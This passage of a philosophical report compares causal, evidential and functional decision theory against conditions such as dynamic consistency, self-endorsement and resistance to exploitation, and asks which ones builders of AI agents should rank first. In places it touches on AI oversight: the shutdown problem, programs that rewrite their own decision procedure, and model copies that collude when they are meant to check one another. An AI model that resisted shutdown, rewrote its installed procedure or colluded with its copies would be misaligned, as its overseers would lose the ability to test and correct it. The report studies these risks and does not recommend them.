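# Which decision-theoretic conditions matter most in designing artificial agents

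## Decision theories, the conditions they are judged by, and the design question

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its options will bring. Most of the field accepts that the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome (how much the agent wants it) by its probability and adding up the products. This rule settles most choices, but it leaves open whether an outcome's probability should reflect only what the option causes or also what the option is a sign of. Usually an option that is a sign of an outcome also causes it, but it can be a sign without being a cause when someone else can forecast the choice and act on the forecast beforehand.

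Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, mostly asking what a rational person should do in them. Builders of AI systems face a related question, because they can choose the procedure a system uses to make decisions. They might want a system that resists swindles, sticks to its plans, never takes an option it knows to be worse, and lets people switch it off. Some of these conditions are incompatible, so builders have to decide which ones to give up first.

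### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print, split the field. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to one-box. Her predictions are right for 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Nothing can now change what the boxes hold. For simplicity, each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

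Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that gives the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it:

$$\mathrm{EDT}(x) = \underset{a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{Obs}=x,\ \mathrm{Act}=a)$$

Here *V* is the utility the agent ends up with, *x* is what it has observed so far, and *a* runs over the available acts. If the agent one-boxes, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, which gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it two-boxes, the box is only 1% likely to be full, which gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. The formula holds fixed only what the agent has already observed, so the probability of anything else, including past events, can vary with the act.

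Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected causal effects:

$$\mathrm{CDT}(x) = \underset{a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x)$$

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation. It treats the act as an imagined intervention and recalculates only the probabilities of things the act can affect. The choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box, so the agent's probability *p* that the box is full stays the same. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor typically foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

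Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newcomer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function, and choose the output that would lead to the best results wherever anyone runs or predicts that function:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a))$$

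*P* stands for the agent's beliefs and *G* for a map of what depends on what. In FDT the intervention is on the output of the decision procedure, whereas in CDT it is on the physical act. Whatever does not depend on the procedure's output stays fixed. The predictor's forecast does depend on it, because she used an accurate model of the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the procedure and the model to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other's display, but if one correctly shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other. An FDT agent therefore compares the same expected payoffs as an EDT agent, $990,000 and $11,000, and takes one box.

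The numbers match, but the reasoning differs, as the smoking lesion problem shows. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, cancer. The agent would enjoy smoking. An EDT agent, on the standard reading, refrains because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The FDT agent treats the two problems differently because a predictor models its decision procedure and a lesion does not.

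CDT needs a causal map, and Pearl has given an account of how to infer one from observation and experiment. Nobody has given a comparable account for the wider map that FDT needs, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. MacAskill (2019) criticizes FDT on this point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, noting that a predictor need not model anybody's reasoning. She might know only that the Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. On the most natural reading, an FDT agent would treat that as mere correlation and take both boxes, which loses the result that was supposed to motivate the theory.

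The right answer to the original problem is also unsettled. The obvious argument for taking one box is that one-boxers end up richer. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives the causalist's reply that two-boxing is still rational, because the agent cannot change what is in the box and the predictor has just been more generous to one-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reason.

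With these payoffs, an EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this low threshold to describe versions of the problem that someone could actually stage, with a predictor who relies on ordinary statistical patterns, and argues that a person should take both boxes in these versions. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction, however, would require simulating the participant's thoughts, so that someone deliberating could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. Because the simulation's choice causally determines what goes into the box, Neal concludes that even a CDT agent takes one box in that case.

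### Acts and policies

Suppose now that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. The agent looks and sees $1,000 and $1,000,000. Judged as a single act, the choice is easy: taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents both take both. (The evidential argument for one box has vanished, because the agent no longer learns anything about the million from its own choice.)

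A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might meet. The policy "take one box if both are full, and both if one is empty" yields $1,000,000 with 99% probability and $1,000 otherwise, or $990,010 on average. The policy "always take both" yields $11,000 on average. The first policy is better, even though taking one box when both are full looks $1,000 worse at that moment. An agent that always takes the act that looks better at the time will follow the second policy and nearly always find the large box empty.

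Updateless choice means following the policy that looked best before the agent made its observations, even when following it now leaves the agent worse off. FDT as written above already does this here, because it does not condition on the observation. Seeing two full boxes only determines which output the agent imagines varying, its answer to "two full boxes", and the forecast varies with that answer. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT ranks whole policies. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. In that case, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she expects the traveller to pay once safe.

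Despite the name, an "updateless" agent can use what it learns. MacAskill tests the idea with an agent that expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that it prefers hummus. Surely it should not order avocado because avocado looked best beforehand. Abram Demski, who works on these theories, replied beneath MacAskill's essay that the best policy as judged from the start is "order whichever you turn out to like", and an agent following it orders hummus. Choosing a policy differs from choosing act by act only where somebody else's behaviour, such as a forecast, depends on what the agent would do with the information. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the idea in everyday terms as cooperating with your past self.

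It is less clear which past self that should be. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers a version of CDT in which the agent follows the policy it would have committed to before its first decision. In its example, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is scanned by the predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. A commitment to one-boxing made before the scan would have caused the predictor to fill the box, so the agent one-boxes. Without the peppermint choice, its first decision comes after the scan, so it two-boxes. It is hard to believe that an unrelated choice about a peppermint should change which boxes the agent takes.

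The distinction has a practical use that involves no exotic predictors. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI model Claude should behave, describes the model's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". Many people send similar messages, so Anthropic asks the model to picture 1,000 different users sending the same one and to choose the best response to all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. For a short list of catastrophic actions, Anthropic sets fixed prohibitions, accepting that the model will act wrongly in a few edge cases in exchange for reliability. This reasoning evaluates policies, but it is not updateless choice, because the other users really exist.

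### The conditions

Decision theorists compare procedures partly by cases like these and partly by general conditions. Six of these conditions matter in the rest of this report, and three of them concern how an agent fares over time or in dealings with others.

An agent resists exploitation if nobody can offer it deals in which it knowingly and voluntarily loses something it could have kept. A money pump exploits an agent through a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than it could have been. Earning less than a rival does not count as being exploited. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that any theory earns less than some other theory if a third party pays people for following the other one. They also note that a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem never volunteers for a loss, since it would pay no more than $1,000 to play. Their Adversarial Offer, in which a seller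 predicts which box a buyer will choose and tends to leave that box empty, is meant to be a case where a CDT agent does volunteer for a loss.

Dynamic consistency requires that when the time comes to act, the agent still wants to do what it earlier judged best to do then. A CDT agent fails this in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Before the scan, binding itself to take one box would raise its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 to do so. After the scan, it wants both boxes. An EDT agent fails in the same way when the boxes are transparent, but it changes its mind when it sees inside.

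A decision procedure is self-endorsing, or reflectively stable, if an agent that uses it and could rewrite it would keep it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in any dilemma where the forecast has already been made. They regard this as disqualifying. Some causal decision theorists reply that changing one's mind over time can be rational.

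The other three conditions apply to a single choice. Causal dominance, the principle behind two-boxing, forbids choosing an act if another does better whatever the facts outside the agent's control. Guaranteed Payoffs, which MacAskill introduced as a test for FDT, requires an agent that is certain of each act's outcome to choose the act with the highest utility. An EDT agent can satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs while violating causal dominance, because causal dominance applies even when the agent does not know what is in the box. An FDT agent violates both in MacAskill's Bomb case, where it knowingly takes a box containing a live bomb to save $100, on the grounds that its choosing that box would almost certainly have kept the bomb out.

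Ratifiability requires that an act still look best by its causal effects once the agent supposes it has chosen that act. Two-boxing is ratifiable, but one-boxing is not, because an agent that has settled on one box believes the box is probably full and would then gain $1,000 by taking both. CDT agents cannot always choose ratifiable acts, because some problems have none. In the Adversarial Offer, whichever box the buyer settles on, the other looks better, and if the buyer settles on neither, both look worth buying.

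| Condition | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists exploitation | Fails against a good enough predictor (disputed) | Refuses the Adversarial Offer, but may fall to other schemes (disputed) | Refuses the Adversarial Offer (disputed beyond that) |
| Dynamic consistency | Fails | Fails | Meets (disputed) |
| Self-endorsement | Fails | Fails with transparent boxes | Meets in "fair" problems (disputed) |
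| Causal dominance | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| Guaranteed Payoffs | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Ratifiability | Fails in some cases | Fails | Fails |

The disputes are of different kinds. A causalist may deny that anyone could predict a CDT agent well enough to exploit it, or may say that such a scheme is an unfair test. For EDT, the dispute is over how far its good record extends, since Conitzer had earlier published a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) against evidential agents in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which involves memory loss. The entries for FDT rest on its proponents' own arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares call the theory reflectively stable only "so far as we know" and only in fair problems, roughly those where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on why, and they concede that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. If MacAskill is right that the theory's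 verdicts are indeterminate, FDT is not a settled procedure that could meet or fail any of the conditions. People can also disagree about how much the undisputed entries matter. Demski accepts the FDT agent's choice in Bomb but denies that it is a mistake, because the policy behind it was the best one available before the note about the bomb turned up.

### The design question

How much a failure in this table matters depends on what the table is used for. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, distinguishes three branches of decision theory. Descriptive decision theory concerns how actual agents behave, and normative decision theory concerns how rational agents behave. Constructive decision theory, Thornley's term for the third branch, concerns how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can create agents that behave that way.

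A condition can carry a different weight in descriptive, normative and design questions. A population of one-boxers would refute causal dominance as a description of how people choose. It would be no evidence against causal dominance as a norm, since people can be irrational, and a philosopher can hold that the norm binds every rational agent however poor it leaves them. A builder can accept that the condition is a true norm of rationality and still leave it out, because the system will do better or behave more safely without it. Thornley's example is the shutdown problem, the problem of building useful agents that will not interfere with their off switch, where some harmless-looking conditions on an agent's preferences are candidates for removal.

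The design question is which of these conditions a builder should protect when a system cannot satisfy them all. Answering it requires a standard of success, which the literature often leaves vague. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors frequently claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. MacAskill finds several meanings of good performance in Yudkowsky and Soares alone, among them the utility of agents who follow a theory, the average over repeated dilemmas, and the results in "fair" cases. He also doubts that the answer to "what should we code into an AI?" will be any of the three theories, and expects something much messier that depends on the system's environment and computing power. That seems right as a forecast about finished systems, but the conditions still need ranking because a messy procedure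 can also be exploitable or inconsistent.

The dispute matters to engineers because software is more likely than a person to face a reliable predictor. The first reason is that other parties can read software. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that if a buyer is a deterministic program and the seller knows its source code, the seller can predict it perfectly by running the program on the same input. Their scheme doesn't require perfect prediction, however. Any accuracy better than a coin toss lets the seller set prices that extract money on average from an orthodox CDT agent that does not randomise.

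Copying also matters, because decision theories disagree about how an agent should act toward a copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reason identically in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Two CDT agents defect, because each reasons that her choice cannot affect her twin's, and get $1,000 each. Two EDT or FDT agents cooperate. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. Humans don't have perfect twins, but a company can run many copies of the same model. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that different notions of rationality may matter for AI agents because they may interact with copies of themselves or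 have access to each other's parameters. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes that agents reason evidentially about their similarity to one another, which allows forms of cooperation that classical game theory rules out. A builder may well not want copies to cooperate, however, if they are supposed to check one another.

A CDT agent may wish before the scan that it could commit itself to taking one box. A human usually cannot act on this wish, because humans cannot commit themselves to arbitrary future acts, but a program with write access to its own code might rewrite itself to take one box. A failure of self-endorsement is therefore also a practical problem, since the procedure the builder installed may not be the one running a month later.

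Designers also can't avoid the question by declining to choose a decision theory. Soares points out in the blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* that AI systems which weigh their options by estimating what each act would cause already behave as CDT agents, whether or not anyone intended it. A team that builds a planner in the ordinary way may therefore have ranked causal dominance above the other conditions without discussing it.

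## The case for dynamic consistency and self-endorsement

Yudkowsky and Soares think that ranking causal dominance first is a mistake. So do two of Soares's co-authors, the philosopher Ben Levinstein and Benja Fallenstein, who worked with Soares and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. They hold that an agent using the right decision procedure should want to keep using it. CDT fails this test because a CDT agent would rewrite itself before facing a dilemma with a good predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares give CDT some credit for revealing its own flaw, but they want to reserve "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses.

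The argument for dynamic consistency and self-endorsement is largely about what to call rational when it is applied to a person, but for the builder of a program that can edit its own code, it is also a prediction of what the program will do. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek summarizes FDT, the proposed replacement, as "be the kind of agent it would be best to be".

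### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Suppose also that the agent puts no value on gratitude or on keeping its word.

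Suppose the driver has taken the agent to the city. A CDT agent keeps the money, because paying would make it $1,000 poorer and nothing it does now can put it back in the desert. An EDT agent compares what it should expect given each act. It already knows that it has survived, so paying would be evidence only that it will have $1,000 less, and it keeps the money too.

In the desert, an agent that can foresee this reasoning knows it won't pay, so any promise it makes is a lie. The driver detects the lie 99 times in 100 and drives off, so the agent loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. An agent that will pay is telling the truth, and the driver believes it 99 times in 100, so it loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average.

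The agent that pays does better even with a much less accurate driver. If she misjudges liars and truth-tellers equally often, she only has to be right more than about 50.03% of the time.

An FDT agent pays. In the city, it compares what would follow if its decision procedure output "pay" on arrival with what would follow if it output "keep the money". The driver's judgement in the desert tracked that output, so the agent compares a loss of $10,990 with a loss of $990,000, even though it is already safe beside the cash machine.

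Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the transparent-box Newcomb problem, with the rescue in place of the million dollars. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is due to framing, because one story makes us picture money in a box and the other makes us picture death in the desert. They also mention that cheating a rescuer has moral overtones. I put more weight on the overtones than they do, since a reader who feels that the agent ought to pay may just be thinking about the duty to keep promises.

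In the desert, CDT and EDT agents both foresee the problem, and either would pay any amount below $979,010 for a device that forced it to pay the driver on arrival. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to perform the act without the binding, which saves the cost of the device and the trouble of foreseeing the need for it. A causalist will reject this inference, because binding yourself in the desert causes the driver to stop, whereas paying in the city causes only the loss of $1,000.

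A related argument starts from economists' usual assumption that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because it takes one box only when it can't see inside, and taking one box usually gets it the million. An FDT agent has no use for a blindfold, since it already acts as it would have committed to act beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments get their force from a third, that FDT agents end up with more utility.

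### When the best policy and the best act disagree

The condition that CDT and EDT agents violate here has a simple formal statement. Let π(*x*) be the act that a policy π assigns to observation *x*, and let the subscript 0 mark an expectation formed before any observation. The best policy is

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}_0(V \mid \pi)$$

and the best act after observing *x* is

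$$a^*(x) = \underset{a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}(V \mid a, x)$$

where the agent works out both expectations by whatever method it favours, causal or otherwise. Dynamic consistency requires that *a*\*(*x*) = π\*(*x*) for every observation the agent might make. (If several acts tie for best, the policy's choice need only be one of them.) In the hitchhiker case, with *x* = "I am in the city", the best policy pays and the best act keeps the money.

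Most of the time the two agree, and it helps to see why. The value of a policy is a weighted sum over the things the agent might observe:

$$\mathbb{E}_0(V \mid \pi) = \sum_x P(x \mid \pi)\, v(x, \pi)$$

Here *v*(*x*, π) is the agent's expected utility after observing *x*, given that it follows π. In an ordinary problem, the probability of observing *x* doesn't depend on the policy, and *v* depends only on the act the policy picks at *x*. The agent can then maximise each term separately, and the best acts together make up the best policy. This fails in the driver's case, because the probability of reaching the city is 0.99 for a payer and 0.01 for a non-payer. An agent that decides in the city by looking only at *v* will refuse to pay, which raises *v* by $1,000 but lowers its weight from 0.99 to 0.01.

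*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that agents that choose a policy do better than agents that decide after observing, wherever the two methods differ, because a policy-chooser can always imitate the other agent but the reverse isn't true. This is correct, but "better" here means higher expected utility as calculated before the observation, and the best policy is by definition the one that maximizes it. A causal decision theorist who denies that the earlier calculation should govern the later choice can accept the mathematics and still keep the money when the policy says to pay.

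The condition is quite weak taken alone, because an agent that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet also never changes its mind. In *Desiderata for decision theory*, a list of conditions for a good decision procedure, Benson-Tilsen thinks it is not too hard to make an agent that is stable in the technical sense, and that the interesting task is to find a natural or interpretable procedure that is stable.

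### The counterfactual mugging

Full consistency requires more than paying the driver. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicted the agent would hand over $100 on tails. If it lands tails, she asks for the $100. The coin lands tails, and the agent knows all this, trusts her, and will never meet her again.

The policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0, so before the toss the agent would prefer to be a payer. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains the agent nothing. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because of being a payer, but the agent who pays here knows it will never receive the $10,000. In the sum above, the policy doesn't change the probability of each observation, but the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

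An agent can treat its choice as settling what every copy and forecast of it does, and still refuse to pay, if it first takes into account that the coin landed tails. Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, timeless decision theory (2010), works this way. The introduction to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the funder Open Philanthropy, gives this refusal as the reason FDT and updateless decision theory superseded timeless decision theory. Benson-Tilsen likewise counts refusal as a failure of stability, because the agent would have committed to paying if asked before the toss.

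The same conversation shows that the demand is unsettled even among its supporters. Abram Demski said that FDT "may or may not be updateless", while Rob Bensinger said the paper meant it to be. Only the updateless version is fully dynamically consistent. Demski also asked which prior an updateless agent should consult, how much of its information it should set aside, and whether realistic agents have a prior at all or just a series of half-coherent belief states. At times Demski has thought that updatelessness is "doomed" and that an agent would need some other reason to pay the mugger.

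Benson-Tilsen raises a difficulty for any system that becomes more capable over time. The system is supposed to coordinate with its earlier versions, but those versions had worse opinions about which policies are good, so it is unclear when it should honour their commitments. A person who swore at fifteen to follow a life plan would have the same problem, and few of us would say that consistency settles whether they should keep following it.

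### Self-endorsement in machines

Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which a program has a plain reason to abandon CDT. The program is about to be copied, and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Mutual cooperation pays each side 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If the program stays as it is, both versions defect and it gets 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy inherits the change and it gets 2. The rewriting happens before the copying and causes the copy to cooperate, so a CDT agent will see its value without any unusual reasoning. (What the program turns into is a further question, because it wouldn't simply become an FDT agent.)

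Benson-Tilsen calls reflective stability "a crucial desideratum" because an analysis of an agent stays relevant only if its assumptions about the agent continue to hold. If a planner replaces the decision procedure that a team tested, the team's results describe a procedure the planner no longer uses.

This seems to me the best argument for self-endorsement as a design condition, and it holds even if CDT is right about rationality. It assumes that the system can rewrite itself, or get someone else to do it, and that the builder chose a procedure worth keeping. A stable procedure with a serious fault would be harder to correct than an unstable one.

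The argument is weaker against CDT as a theory of rational choice. Causalists such as Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept the inconsistency as rational, and people can benefit from being a certain kind of agent even if that kind of agent acts irrationally. If an eccentric billionaire rewarded people for believing something false, it might be worth taking a pill to acquire the belief, but the belief would still be false. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that predictors are different from the billionaire.

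### FDT's version of dominance

Causalists defend taking both boxes by appealing to dominance, and Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the principle comes in several versions. One act dominates another if it does better whatever the facts, but this depends on which facts you hold fixed when you imagine switching acts. CDT holds the forecast fixed, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to imagining that a working calculator shows the wrong sum.

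In FDT's version of dominance, act *a* dominates act *b* if switching the procedure's output from *b* to *a* is sometimes better and never worse, holding fixed how everything else depends on that output. The forecast in Newcomb's problem changes with the output, so switching to two boxes leaves the agent worse off. By this standard, FDT agents never choose a dominated act. Evidential decision theorists could define their own version, in which refusing to smoke "dominates" in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance can't serve as a neutral test between theories, since each theory passes under its own definition.

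FDT's version inherits the lack of an account of what depends on what, but Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, argues that the worst of this problem arises only for agents that are certain which procedure they run. A machine that can read its own source code might be such an agent.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) offers a case meant to make causal dominance look bad. Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already chosen where to go, and he predicts perfectly where you will be. You can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to you. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501.

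| Your choice | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

In every column, Olympus is worth less than either city, so a CDT agent won't climb it. But Death is always where the agent is, so the only outcomes that ever happen are those on the diagonal, worth 0, 0 and 500. An FDT agent climbs and gets 500, while a CDT agent dies in one of the cities and gets 0.

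### Whether FDT agents get the most utility

After addressing dominance, Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on results. They imagine hearing that a beloved daughter has adopted a decision theory. They say everyone should be glad if it is FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want, and that it would be odd to have to hide the textbooks containing the "correct" theory from her.

In *New paper* (2017), its announcement of an earlier version of the Damascus paper, MIRI said that FDT beats all earlier theories in every case the paper considers. That is an overstatement, because EDT agents also climb Olympus and get the same 500 as FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful, and accept that no theory can beat all others in all settings.

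Schwarz objects that whether FDT agents do better depends on which cases you count. Suppose a blackmailer can do $1,000,000 of damage, wants $1,000, and writes only to people she expects to pay. Among agents who receive her letter, CDT agents pay and lose $1,000, while FDT agents refuse and lose $1,000,000. FDT agents come out ahead only when the count includes the letters they never received. Yudkowsky and Soares endorse counting those cases. If the blackmailer mistakenly writes to 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses even when it knows she wrote to it by mistake. Once her error rate passes 0.1%, it pays.

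Schwarz agrees that it makes sense for an engineer who wants an agent to score well over its lifetime to consider how the agent's dispositions affect the choices it comes to face. But Schwarz thinks the engineer could instead keep CDT and change what the agent wants. A CDT agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Similarly, a hitchhiker that minds breaking its word by more than $1,000 will pay the driver. The engineer has to anticipate the situations in which the new wants will be needed, and the agent will also act on them in other situations. Still, this approach may be much easier to build than FDT for cases that come up often.

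*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that the more people follow FDT, the better off everyone appears to be, assuming that people are partly transparent to one another and make partly correlated decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this kind of benefit with ten people who can each spend $1,000 to vote. Each voter gets $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. Ten CDT agents who know one another's theory stay at home unless they already expect the others to vote, while ten FDT agents vote. However, a benefit to everyone does not prove that a follower of FDT does better than a neighbour who follows another theory.

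Counting is even harder in a case called Murder Lesion. An agent can shoot a tyrant, which is worth 10 if the shot hits and −30 if it misses. Not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and all of their shots miss. One in ten people without it shoot, and all of their shots hit. Two thirds of shooters therefore miss, and the average shooter gets about −17.

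*Cheating Death in Damascus* works through a reading of the case on which an FDT agent shoots anyway. The agent's deliberation doesn't affect whether it has the lesion, so it puts the risk of missing at one in five and the value of the shot at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Levinstein and Soares attribute the poor average outcome of those who shoot to factors outside FDT's control. That is a reasonable defence, but causalists say the same about two-boxers and their empty boxes. The two sides disagree about whether the agent's choice controls a forecast, unlike a lesion, and we can't settle that by adding up winnings.

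### The restriction to fair problems

A mind reader could always reward people for following some rival theory, so Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the dilemma at hand. They say Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor pays for an act, while the billionaire's offer is unfair because it pays for a state of mind. They know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically loses to a rival.

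Causalists have a different view of which problems are fair. Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis argued that Newcomb-like problems unfairly punish rational behaviour, since CDT agents can't help being CDT agents. One could call a problem fair if what the agent is offered doesn't depend on a forecast of its choice or on the choices of its copies. No rival would beat CDT in such problems. Each side can define fairness so that its own theory wins, so critics suspect that restricting the comparison to fair problems begs the question.

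In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that their own version handles badly. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, so the problem looks fair. Yet an FDT agent always loses, because the copy always acts the same way, while a CDT agent might win. They propose giving the CDT agent the matching problem, in which it must act differently from a copy of itself, but they say they don't know how to construct such problems in a principled way.

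The remedy appears in a footnote, but FDT's best-known successes rely on it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an FDT agent gets $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation, while a CDT agent facing the same cooperative partner would defect and get $1,001,000. FDT does better than CDT here only if each agent plays against a partner who shares its theory.

Schwarz gives a case that depends on the same point. Someone is deciding whether to have children, which would make their life miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather exist in misery than not at all. So an FDT agent has children, while a CDT agent with the same father stays childless and happy. But a CDT agent whose father followed CDT would probably never have been born.

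Deciding which comparison is right matters less to a builder than to a philosopher. When a company installs a decision procedure in a model and runs a million copies, the copies share that procedure, so the matched comparison describes what will happen when they meet. When the system deals with outsiders, what matters is how they will treat it. If they are likely to forecast its acts and respond to the forecasts, FDT's advantages are real. If they are likely to penalise it for using FDT, then, as Schwarz says, a wise engineer won't build an FDT agent. A builder can investigate both possibilities without a definition of fairness.

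### What MIRI wanted the theory for

MIRI's researchers said they did this work to show that we understand what a good decision is, rather than to install FDT in an AI system. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that takes a description of any environment and identifies the best decision in it, though they said nobody could actually run it. They thought that someone who can't say in theory what finding the best decision means is probably not ready to build shortcuts that look for it in practice. They argued that testing wouldn't be enough, because a very capable system may meet situations that its programmers never imagined.

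Benson-Tilsen describes the aim as becoming "unconfused" about reasoning and choice, and accepts that people may be able to build capable and safe AI systems without a deeper theory of decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent with a realistic model of the world could not solve any of the three theories' formulas by going through every possible act, so the formulas are impractical to implement directly. But they also say that programmers will need practical alternatives to CDT and EDT as AI systems increasingly interact with one another.

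In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI said that the community there generally favours updateless choice. He added that one might still prefer to build tools that are not updateless and do not identify with their algorithm, to keep them under control.

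## The case for resisting exploitation

Comparing winnings did little to settle the dispute between CDT and its rivals, because each side can say that the richer agents were offered better options. Some critics of CDT therefore look for a deal that a CDT agent would accept and lose from, even though it could decline and keep everything it had. A causalist can't explain that loss by saying that the agent made the best of a bad situation.

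Newcomb's problem doesn't show that causal decision theory (CDT) makes an agent exploitable, because a CDT agent never leaves it poorer. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed the Adversarial Offer as a case in which a CDT agent does lose money on average.

### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer to leave, so both boxes hold money if she expected no purchase. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows the rules and her record, and has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

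The box the buyer takes holds $3 only if the seller guessed wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. The buyer pays $1 and gets back an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, for an average loss of $0.25, while a buyer who takes neither box loses nothing.

To see why a CDT agent buys anyway, let *p*₁ be its probability that the seller predicted B1, *p*₂ its probability that she predicted B2, and *p*₀ its probability that she predicted no purchase. The three add up to 1. B1 holds money if she predicted B2 or no purchase, and B2 holds money if she predicted B1 or no purchase, so

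$$P(\text{money in B1}) + P(\text{money in B2}) = (p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \geq 1$$

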